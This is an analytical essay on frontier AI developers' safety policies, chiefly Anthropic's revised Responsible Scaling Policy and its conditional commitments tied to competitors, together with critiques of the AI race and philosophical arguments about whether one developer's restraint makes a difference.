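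Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This is true in the sense that a company may be unable to protect a model from a determined state, and shouldn't promise that it will. But any company can decline to train a model that it can't protect, and by doing so Anthropic could follow the recommendation alone, even though it can't control the safety of the whole industry. Its real objection is that declining might make the world less safe because others would carry on, which is a prediction about its rivals.

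Some recommendations would be easier for developers to follow if they adopted them together. Anthropic suggests security at roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels, but it bases the requirement on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as possible thieves. An agreement would therefore reduce the protection each company needed and make it safer for each to wait.

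### The three competitor scenarios

An appendix to the policy sets out conditional commitments for three situations. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic must do | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic, on "clear evidence" |
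| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed | Anthropic, on "strong evidence" |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Anthropic, on "strong evidence" |

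When Anthropic is ahead, the size of its lead limits how long it must delay. If it were eight months ahead and needed five months of safety work, it would have to do the work. If it needed twelve, the duty would end when it judged that its rivals had nearly caught up, whether or not the model was safe. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The company also doesn't define "soon".

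Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so the least careful one determines whether it applies. Suppose four rivals have highly capable models, and three have shown that theirs are safe. If the fourth has not, the commitment does not require Anthropic to match the three, though it might choose to.

If two developers adopted this commitment and had no other serious rivals, it could sustain precautions they were both already taking, but it would not oblige either to start. Once both could show that their models were safe, each would have to keep its models safe for as long as the other did. If neither could show this, one would have to take precautions first, without a guarantee that the other would follow.

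The upleveling commitment covers only safeguards that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost than its competitor, and doesn't require a delay. The same limit affects the race to the top, which spreads inexpensive practices more easily than expensive ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, that the appendix omits the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safety measures. He presumes that in that case Anthropic would go ahead as long as it thought its own safeguards and chances were sufficiently better than the competitor's.

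Anthropic partly answered this kind of criticism in April. It added that the appendix doesn't prevent it from holding models back in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic said on its website that this had always been true and that the new wording only made it clearer. The addition confirms that Anthropic may pause, but it doesn't create the duty to pause that the earlier policy had seemed to promise.

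Anthropic judges for itself whether any of the scenarios applies. It says it will often lack enough information and will have to use its best judgment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, makes the final decisions on risk assessments and any resulting development plans. Outside reviewers can criticise a published assessment but can't overrule it. Anthropic's own staff therefore decide whether competitors are careful enough for the policy to bind Anthropic, and the company would lose money if it were bound.

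### When other developers' risks justify going ahead

The policy has separate rules for the case that Mowshowitz describes. They apply when Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk. It must then publish four further pieces of analysis:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
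- how much the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what good would come from keeping its models or developing better ones, including for safety research and policy;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the assessment. The trust is independent of the shareholders and helps choose the company's directors. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve an assessment and then share it with both bodies.

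These rules make it harder to use the marginal-risk argument without disclosing the absolute risk, because Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers. But the rules set no level of absolute risk above which a company can no longer use the argument, although Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

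These policies also rest on an assumption about what other developers will do. In a footnote, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid a rival's risks by acting alone, but the two companies could avoid them together, as could a government that regulates both.

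In the earlier example of three very dangerous developers, each could treat the risk from the other two as unavoidable and truthfully report that it added only a little. All three boards could approve these reports, and a catastrophe would still be almost certain. Each developer would be treating as fixed a risk that the other two could reduce.

Requiring Anthropic to account for its lobbying is a partial remedy, because the company must explain what it has done to change the conditions it treats as fixed. But the rule sets no standard for how much the company must do, and critics say Anthropic should lobby much harder.

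### The automated-research threshold in November 2026

Within months of adopting the new policy, Anthropic was close to the threshold on which its main commitments about competitors depend. It also changed the definition of the threshold twice. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not apply if AI tools merely kept the overall pace steady while other sources of progress ran out. Under that definition, AI could do much of the research without triggering the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

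Experts with access to the same private data disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) recounts the dispute in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article in the Future Shock newsletter. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

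On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it said it was uncertain about this. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

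Judging the threshold by forecasts has an advantage, because by the time tests detect faster progress, the research that caused it has already happened. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

But the competitor scenarios are hard to apply to a forecast. Two of them concern a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic didn't identify one in its announcement. The scenario for a company in the lead also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply before such a model exists. According to Zinner, however, Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or when it expects them. Even if one is imminent, Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The commitment to match careful competitors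 requires strong evidence about every developer at that level. Based on what is publicly known, Anthropic could meet the threshold without taking on any duty to delay.

In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. That page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest. According to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026), the company had by then delayed training its next model by six weeks. The policy leaves it free to do so at any time.

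Outsiders have little evidence for judging the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a sensible reason in a race, but the secrecy makes conditional promises harder to use. In the appendix, Anthropic hopes developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" that they are putting safety first. A rival with a similar policy would need to know how capable Anthropic's models were and how well it controlled them, and Anthropic has reasons to keep part of that secret from rivals in particular.

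### How other developers' clauses differ

Other developers also let their safeguards depend on competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer builds or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

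This clause is narrower than Anthropic's version 3 in that OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it has evidence of a less careful rival, so it stays cautious when it is unsure. But the clause sets OpenAI's minimum relative to the other developer's. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could be more protective and still have weak safeguards. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise helps little when a rival is very dangerous, because almost any added risk then looks small by comparison.

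Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only one developer adopted them. It added that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic later made a similar division between company plans and industry-wide recommendations. The framework gives Google DeepMind more discretion than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because it doesn't require proof that a particular rival has done something dangerous.

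Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the most serious level of danger only if it would enable a catastrophe that people could not bring about without it. If a rival's public model already gave the same help, Meta's model might not reach that level, in which case Meta would have no safeguards to relax and no exception to announce. A comparison built into the definition is therefore harder for outsiders to notice than an escape clause, even when the effect is similar.

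Together, these policies could let one careless developer lower standards at other companies. Suppose a company releases a dangerous model with few protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards to a level slightly above that company's, Google DeepMind may decide that some of its own are no longer worthwhile, and Meta may find that its next model adds no unique danger. Each would be responding to a real change, but the second and third to act would also be responding to danger that the others' decisions had added. None of the policies requires a developer to relax its safeguards.

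There is some evidence of a general retreat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that even the leaders in safety practices, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are backing away from earlier commitments. For safety frameworks, the institute gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. It campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so its grades reflect a demanding standard. It still ranked Anthropic first after the company had dropped its promise.

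### The dispute over the dropped promise

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on LessWrong. Well before this, he had recommended voluntary commitments that would require certain safeguards once a model had certain capabilities. In that proposal, which a reader quotes in the comments, he suggested that companies could include an escape clause in case a developer not following the same rules came close to building more capable models than theirs.

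Without such a clause, a company that kept a promise made in calmer times might let a careless rival take the lead. Companies might also refuse to make early promises if they could never get out of them. But Karnofsky's suggested clause applies only when a less careful developer is about to pull ahead. Anthropic's version 3 goes further and lets the company continue even if no such rival exists.

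The reader who quoted the proposal was complaining about "conversations I've had with Anthropic employees" over several years, not about what Karnofsky himself had said. In those conversations, the employees had not described the policy as depending on what every other company did. Both sides could feel that they had been accurate. The 2024 policy contained an escape clause, so a careful reader could have known that the promise had limits. But its summary described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models, and people who relied on the summary or on conversations would have expected a firmer promise.

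Amodei argues that responsible practices spread partly because people choose employers for them. Someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop can't easily undo that decision when the promise changes. If recruits learn to trust such promises less, a company gains less by making them, and the race to the top weakens.

In another post about the new policy, subtitled *A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic hopes to promote its industry-wide recommendations partly by setting an example. By declining to bind itself to them, it has shown competitors that even a company that takes the danger seriously considers the disadvantages too great. Anthropic could reply that an honest statement of what it will do alone is a better example than a promise it expects to break. That reply is fair, but it gives other developers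 no reason to promise more than Anthropic does.

He objects more broadly that a promise is not a commitment if its author can rewrite it. He says he would accept the word if Anthropic made clear that it could not modify a promise as needed, or at least that it would have to follow a slower and clear procedure. Under the policy's existing procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object.

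Both sides can cite the policy's history. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of insiders its ASL-3 security had to protect against, and later that month it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic publicly recorded all three changes and gave a technical reason for each, but each also made the policy easier to satisfy.

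Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gave more power to the people who check the company's reasoning, but the February rewrite had weakened the rule they check it against. Whether the changes are an improvement overall depends on how much outsiders can do with what they learn, since a critical review may embarrass the company or alarm a legislator but doesn't stop a training run.

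According to Williams and Freund's account of the rewrite, some safeguards that Anthropic had presented as unilateral promises became recommendations for the industry. Others, including the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, remained binding whatever competitors did. The account therefore doesn't support the claim that Anthropic abandoned its commitments or the claim that it only clarified them. The company gave up the promise that could have required it to stop building more capable models, and it can keep most of the remaining promises while it continues to build them.

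## The case that developers help create the race they call inevitable

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected its rivals to carry on. Critics reply that developers like Anthropic helped create both the rivals and the expectation. They make four charges, any of which could be true without the others: that people worried about AI gave up on coordination without trying it, that each company founded to be safer than the last added another competitor, that talk of inevitability makes decisions look like facts, and that the people who call the race unstoppable make money from it.

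### Giving up on coordination

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts describes a double standard among people who feared that AI might kill everyone. For about fifteen years they had tried to work out how to build a godlike AI that would be perfectly good, knowing this was extremely ambitious. But many of them thought preventing dangerous AI was hopeless because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace thinks it is far from obvious that slowing AI down is harder than building a safe machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else builds a dangerous one. She argues that people should think hard before ruling out a slowdown, but doesn't claim that one would work.

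Scott Alexander, a blogger who disagrees with many of the developers' critics, gives a similar history in *Against SURA* (2026). He writes that until about 2023, the conventional wisdom among people working on AI safety was that a global pause had only a slim chance. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, they "rightly concluded" that the chance was better than they had thought. They had assumed, without testing it, that public and political indifference was nearly fixed, and they learned otherwise from events. Alexander now thinks they have overcorrected, so Grace's charge describes the years before 2023 better than the years since.

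Grace suspects that people tend to treat any pressure above zero as infinite. If a delay can't last forever, they count it as no delay, and if a law won't stop every dangerous project, they call it worthless. She points out that commercial pressure is often weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. This shows that a valuable technology can sit unused for a decade, but not that anyone can slow a technology once several rich companies are competing to build it.

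She also doubts that AI development is an arms race in the usual sense. In her model of an ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each side then does better by building, whatever the other does. For AI she adds a 50 per cent chance that if anyone builds, everyone loses 10 units and there is nothing left to win. Building is still the better choice if the rival builds, since it loses 6 units on average and holding back loses 10. But if the rival holds back, a player should hold back too, because it then loses nothing, while building would lose it 1 unit on average.

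If her other numbers stay the same, this pattern holds for any chance of catastrophe between 45 and 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent, each player should always build, and few people at the companies think the danger is that high. But Grace says she made up the numbers, and human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for a research programme. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of a hundred units, then once its chance exceeds about 8 per cent, a player does best to hold back if its rival holds back. Joe Carlsmith's estimate is higher. On those assumptions, a developer gains by racing only if it expects its rival to race.

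In a more detailed model, Grace found a case in which a developer should go as slowly as possible even though its rival is racing. In this case, unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a developer that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of finishing first. But half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival, and making the likely winner safer matters more than winning. The result depends on the rival using that work, which a careless rival might not do.

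Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI is very dangerous, and all are racing to build it. In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace asks whether anyone really thinks a mutual pause would fail to happen if the four talked and decided they wanted one. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was on a world-champion team at the board game Diplomacy. They would also need China's leader, but she asks what exactly makes him impossible to talk to.

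Some of her questions have answers. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under competition law. The chief executives also dislike each other. At a summit in India in February, the prime minister asked the executives on stage to join hands, and Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, refused, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters story. The four also can't speak for Meta or for a Chinese laboratory.

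These obstacles put a pause beyond any one company's control, but governments can change competition law and two executives can end a quarrel. The media scholar Dave Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei proposed in September that developers slow down together. So Grace was right that these people could begin, but her post doesn't settle the harder question of whether they could finish.

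### Each careful newcomer is another competitor

A belief is self-fulfilling when acting on it makes it true. Suppose someone believes that a careless company is about to build powerful AI, and so starts a more careful one. Now two companies have a reason to hurry, and the founders of a third can cite the race between them as a reason to join it.

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015 because Altman and Musk didn't want Google to be first. In late 2020 Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and, by Tech Brew's (2026) count, roughly fourteen senior researchers to found Anthropic. Musk has since started xAI, and Ilya Sutskever has started Safe Superintelligence. An article in the Barrington Hills Observer (2023) describes founders who believed that they alone had the morals and skill to keep AI safe. According to the article, "Each schism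 created more competition," and the competition pushed the companies to move faster.

It is difficult to measure how much developers speed up the race, but there is good evidence about November 2022. Daily Sabah cites four people familiar with the matter who say OpenAI had considered launching a chat-based assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March, the rumours brought the release forward by more than three months.

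Anthropic was delaying the release of its first Claude model, but OpenAI reacted to the project anyway. A delay does little to calm a rival that knows about the model but not about the delay. Telling OpenAI about it might have helped, if OpenAI had believed it.

Google already had similar technology before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reports. In another interview he mentioned a gap of about nine months, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*. Pichai was defending Google against the charge that it missed its chance, so he had a reason to make the gap sound short. But if he is roughly right, the public would have had something like ChatGPT within a year even without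 OpenAI.

Critics have a stronger case about investment than about release dates. The journalist Karen Hao concludes in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors didn't invest heavily in ever larger models until ChatGPT appeared. Google's leaders had resisted a proposal from the company's head of research to pool its computing power for one giant model. Chinese investors also waited for proof that such models could be a viable business. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that ChatGPT set off a "code red" at Google and that the company then sped up.

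Hao also describes how OpenAI came to train GPT-3, the model that led to ChatGPT. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer at a time when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Amodei wanted to hurry for the sake of safety, because a bigger lead would give OpenAI more time before careless rivals caught up. Instead, those rivals learned what to build from the success of GPT-3 and then ChatGPT.

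If Hao is right, OpenAI may have made the race start years earlier than it otherwise would have. Nobody can say how many years, because Google had invented the underlying design and had capable researchers pushing to scale it up. Anthropic's founding probably sped up the race less. Its founders had already done their most influential work at OpenAI, and they would presumably have kept improving OpenAI's models if they had stayed. The split may even have weakened OpenAI for a while.

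Since then, each company's successes have prompted the other to speed up similar work. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto models that reason step by step after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. After Anthropic's programming tool took off in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. Daily Sabah doesn't estimate how much time either response saved.

Several developers would very likely have appeared anyway, because Google, Meta and a number of Chinese companies had the staff and the money. But the founders may still have brought the race forward by years. The sequence of foundings explains a good deal about when the race began but much less about why it continues, because the companies that joined late now have customers, shareholders and plans of their own.

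The reasoning behind the foundings is still in use. If nobody achieves a global pause, Alexander's backup plan is for the most safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible. They would then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted, spend the time on alignment, and release their AI just before anyone else caught up. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as openly racing to dominate, because both rest on the argument that we are the good guys, so we should accelerate.

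Buterin's objection has force because the other side can reason the same way. If an American company and a Chinese one each consider themselves the careful party, each one's sprint takes away the lead the other hoped to use for safety. Alexander can answer that his plan is only for use if a pause fails, but a company has to build its lead beforehand, while a pause might still succeed, and going fast gives the others a reason to refuse one.

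### What two essays can show about inevitability

Some critics think developers write about AI in a way that makes their own decisions look like facts of history. The most detailed attempt to show this is Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a close reading of two essays that chief executives wrote for the general public. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer, appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. Barkett argues that rivals have reasons to sound different, so anything the essays share probably reflects the companies' position as well as personal taste.

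The method, called critical discourse analysis, involves asking what a text includes and leaves out, what its wording suggests, and what position its author holds. Barkett found four techniques in both essays:

- *Self-exemption*: the author disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, before predicting cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
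- *Teleological naturalization*: AI appears as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" in two sentences and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked".
- *Qualified acknowledgment*: the author admits a risk, but the admission doesn't change the conclusion.
- *Implicit indispensability*: the promised future seems to need the author's company, although the essay says nothing about competitors, revenue or investors.

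Barkett's most convincing point is that neither essay describes a future in which AI arrives more slowly or somebody else leads its development. The phrase "Deep learning worked" also leaves out the people who decided to spend the money. In Hao's account of GPT-3, the model's size was a choice that colleagues disputed.

Some of the quotations are weaker evidence. Altman writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", so he includes human choice. Barkett also relies on a sentence where Amodei says that humanity "was already headed" toward democracy and the rule of law, but that sentence is not about powerful AI, and it begins "If not inevitably". Amodei's claim in January 2026 that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor is a much clearer example, but it comes from a later essay.

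Reading two essays can show that they share a pattern, but not why the authors wrote that way, whether any reader believed them, or whether AI arrived sooner as a result. Barkett says the study has no evidence about readers and no comparable company that writes differently. Barkett also considers whether the authors wanted to reassure investors or were copying a fashion, and finds these explanations incomplete, but two texts are too few to decide. The wording also can't show that the claim of inevitability is false, because someone describing a truly unstoppable process would also write as though nobody had chosen it.

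Barkett expects the pattern to last because it comes from the companies' position. Later evidence is mixed. Amodei now writes about choosing the speed of AI development, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "we have a choice in front of us". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also spoke to the council, quotes that line in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) and says the chief executives don't act as if they believe it.

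There is a little evidence that employees have come to see the race as fixed. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described "this atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton writes that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He adds that "this is technology that we are choosing to build". These are two people's impressions, and neither blames an essay for the belief. But employees who think the race is fixed are less likely to press their employers to slow down, so the belief, wherever it came from, could help keep the race going.

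### Who gains from an unstoppable race

There is reason to be suspicious when a company says the race is unstoppable, because the claim lets it present its most profitable course as the responsible one. Karpf writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that new technologies tend to develop in whatever direction the money is. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

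Karpf also argues that every part of Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic. For example, the plan asks other developers to accept outside evaluators on their premises, which Anthropic had already agreed to do. Karpf doubts that this would restrain anyone. Either the industry would pay the evaluators as well as it pays engineers, or they would earn far less than the engineers they work beside and soon apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose fraud Arthur Andersen failed to expose.

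Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press, and announced its six-week training delay eleven days later. A critic can point out that the share sale went ahead and the delay was short, but a defender can reply that the company slowed its research just after gaining public shareholders who might object.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander answers a cruder form of the charge, that companies invented the danger to sell products or get favourable laws. He points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that unaffiliated experts agree with them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent.

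This is a good defence of the warnings, but it doesn't address Karpf's argument, because he accepts that Amodei means them. Someone can sincerely fear AI and still be too ready to believe that holding back is useless. Altman's 2015 email is better evidence on that point. He already thought that nobody could stop AI when he had no AI company to profit from, although he proposed starting one in the same email.

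A self-interested argument can still be sound, as when a surgeon who is paid to operate recommends an operation the patient needs. But the interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. Coxon is a useful witness because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he still thinks the competitive pressure is real. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that he told the Wall Street Journal the company's safety work was sincere but that "if you’re under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So shareholders didn't make up the pressure, though this doesn't show that nobody could relieve it.

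Money and careers may also affect people outside the companies. Raymond Douglas argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (2026) that AI safety organisations put too much effort into working with developers and too little into public pressure. The largest funder in the field, Coefficient Giving, secured a seat on OpenAI's board with a very large grant, but has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Its former chief executive has joined Anthropic. Much of this is Douglas's impression, but if he is right, it helps explain the neglect Grace complained about, since many people best placed to campaign for a slowdown had friends at the companies or hoped to work there.

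### Whether careful staff should leave

In October 2026, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. His own work helped make current AI possible, and he says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He asks the companies' staff to consider whether they are doing the same.

Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly access to information and resources. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the arguments that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely. Bengio has an interest of his own, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit developing AI meant to be safe by design, and he tells his readers that it needs people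 like them. This interest doesn't prove him wrong, just as owning shares doesn't prove Amodei wrong.

Alexander opposes a policy he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", under which safety-minded staff would quit regardless of their role or how their company compares with others. The obvious objection is that the most cautious people would leave and the race would continue without them. If the companies then built superintelligence anyway, they would have weaker alignment teams when they most needed strong ones.

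This objection is stronger for some jobs than for others. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so his leaving slightly reduced the effort going into the race. Benton worked on safety, so his leaving made Anthropic somewhat less cautious, but he continued doing safety work at METR, the outside evaluator.

Departures can also change what the public and politicians do. Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views, and lawmakers began calling for regulation. Others had resigned with similar warnings before, but according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and that Anthropic was not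 clearly on track to prevent it. The warning therefore became news because Coxon resigned and colleagues who had stayed supported it. A fiftieth resignation would probably attract less attention, and by then there might be nobody like Hubinger left at Anthropic to support the warning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), agrees with Alexander that a global pause will probably fail and that people should prepare for that. He isn't sure, but he still expects that moderate calls to stop will do some good even if the race goes on. On the evidence so far, Bengio's advice looks better for people who make models more capable than for people who make them safer.

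### How to tell whether a developer caused the pressure

A developer caused the pressure it cites to the extent that its rivals would have moved more slowly without that developer. The most direct evidence would be a rival's plans from before and after it learned what the developer was doing. The change in ChatGPT's launch date is evidence of this kind, though it comes from unnamed sources rather than dated documents. Companies rarely publish their plans, so more of this evidence will probably come from court cases, as the OpenAI founders' emails did.

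Google's budget records would also be useful evidence. If they showed that Google had already approved vast spending on language models before November 2022, Hao's argument would be much weaker. If they showed that Google approved the money in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and gave ChatGPT as the reason, OpenAI would have little ground for saying that Google's effort was coming anyway.

A developer could also slow down publicly and see whether its rivals do the same. The rivals would have to know about the delay and believe in it, and other explanations, such as a shortage of chips, would have to be ruled out. If rivals with enough chips and money slowed down, that would be good evidence that the developer had been pushing them to go faster. If they kept to their schedules, it would show only that the developer isn't pushing them now. ChatGPT showed that people will pay for chatbots,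 and OpenAI can't undo that. Google won't go back to its 2022 plans just because OpenAI pauses for a few months. So a developer may have caused much of the pressure and still be unable to remove it alone.

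## What changes if one developer holds back

A developer that can't remove the competitive pressure on its own may conclude that nothing it does on its own makes a difference. Weapons scientists and arms sellers reached the same conclusion long before AI companies existed, and philosophers have argued about whether it excuses them.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas-chamber supervisor could say the same, and few people would accept it from them. Yet anyone who judges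 an act by the difference it makes to the outcome will find the excuse hard to refute.

A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this reply fails. If the question includes all the relevant facts, it becomes "what if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever another would otherwise take it?", and the answer is the same as for one scientist. If it leaves those facts out, relying on it can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a country facing a nuclear-armed enemy might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, and then be destroyed.

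Glover prefers to look for consequences that the excuse leaves out. The scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, which the other applicants might not have chosen. His refusal may make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues who know him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he will have to lie for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

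Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them *spirals*. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. One company's restraint could start a spiral if it made restraint easier for a second company, whose restraint then made it easier for a third. A decision to race could spread in the same way. Glover warns that people can seldom tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, and he accepts that side effects won't always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might influence nobody. Frontier developers are more likely to influence one another, because there are only a handful of them and they watch each other closely.

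The excuse also fails when many people each do a little harm. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is answerable for a share of it, however small. Voting is different, because a vote has no direct effect unless it changes who wins.

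When several companies speed up AI, their effects add up. If ten companies each bring a dangerous system forward by a week, it arrives ten weeks early, and each is responsible for its own week even though the other nine also contributed. If one company held back, the system would arrive a week later, but that may not change whether anyone builds it at all.

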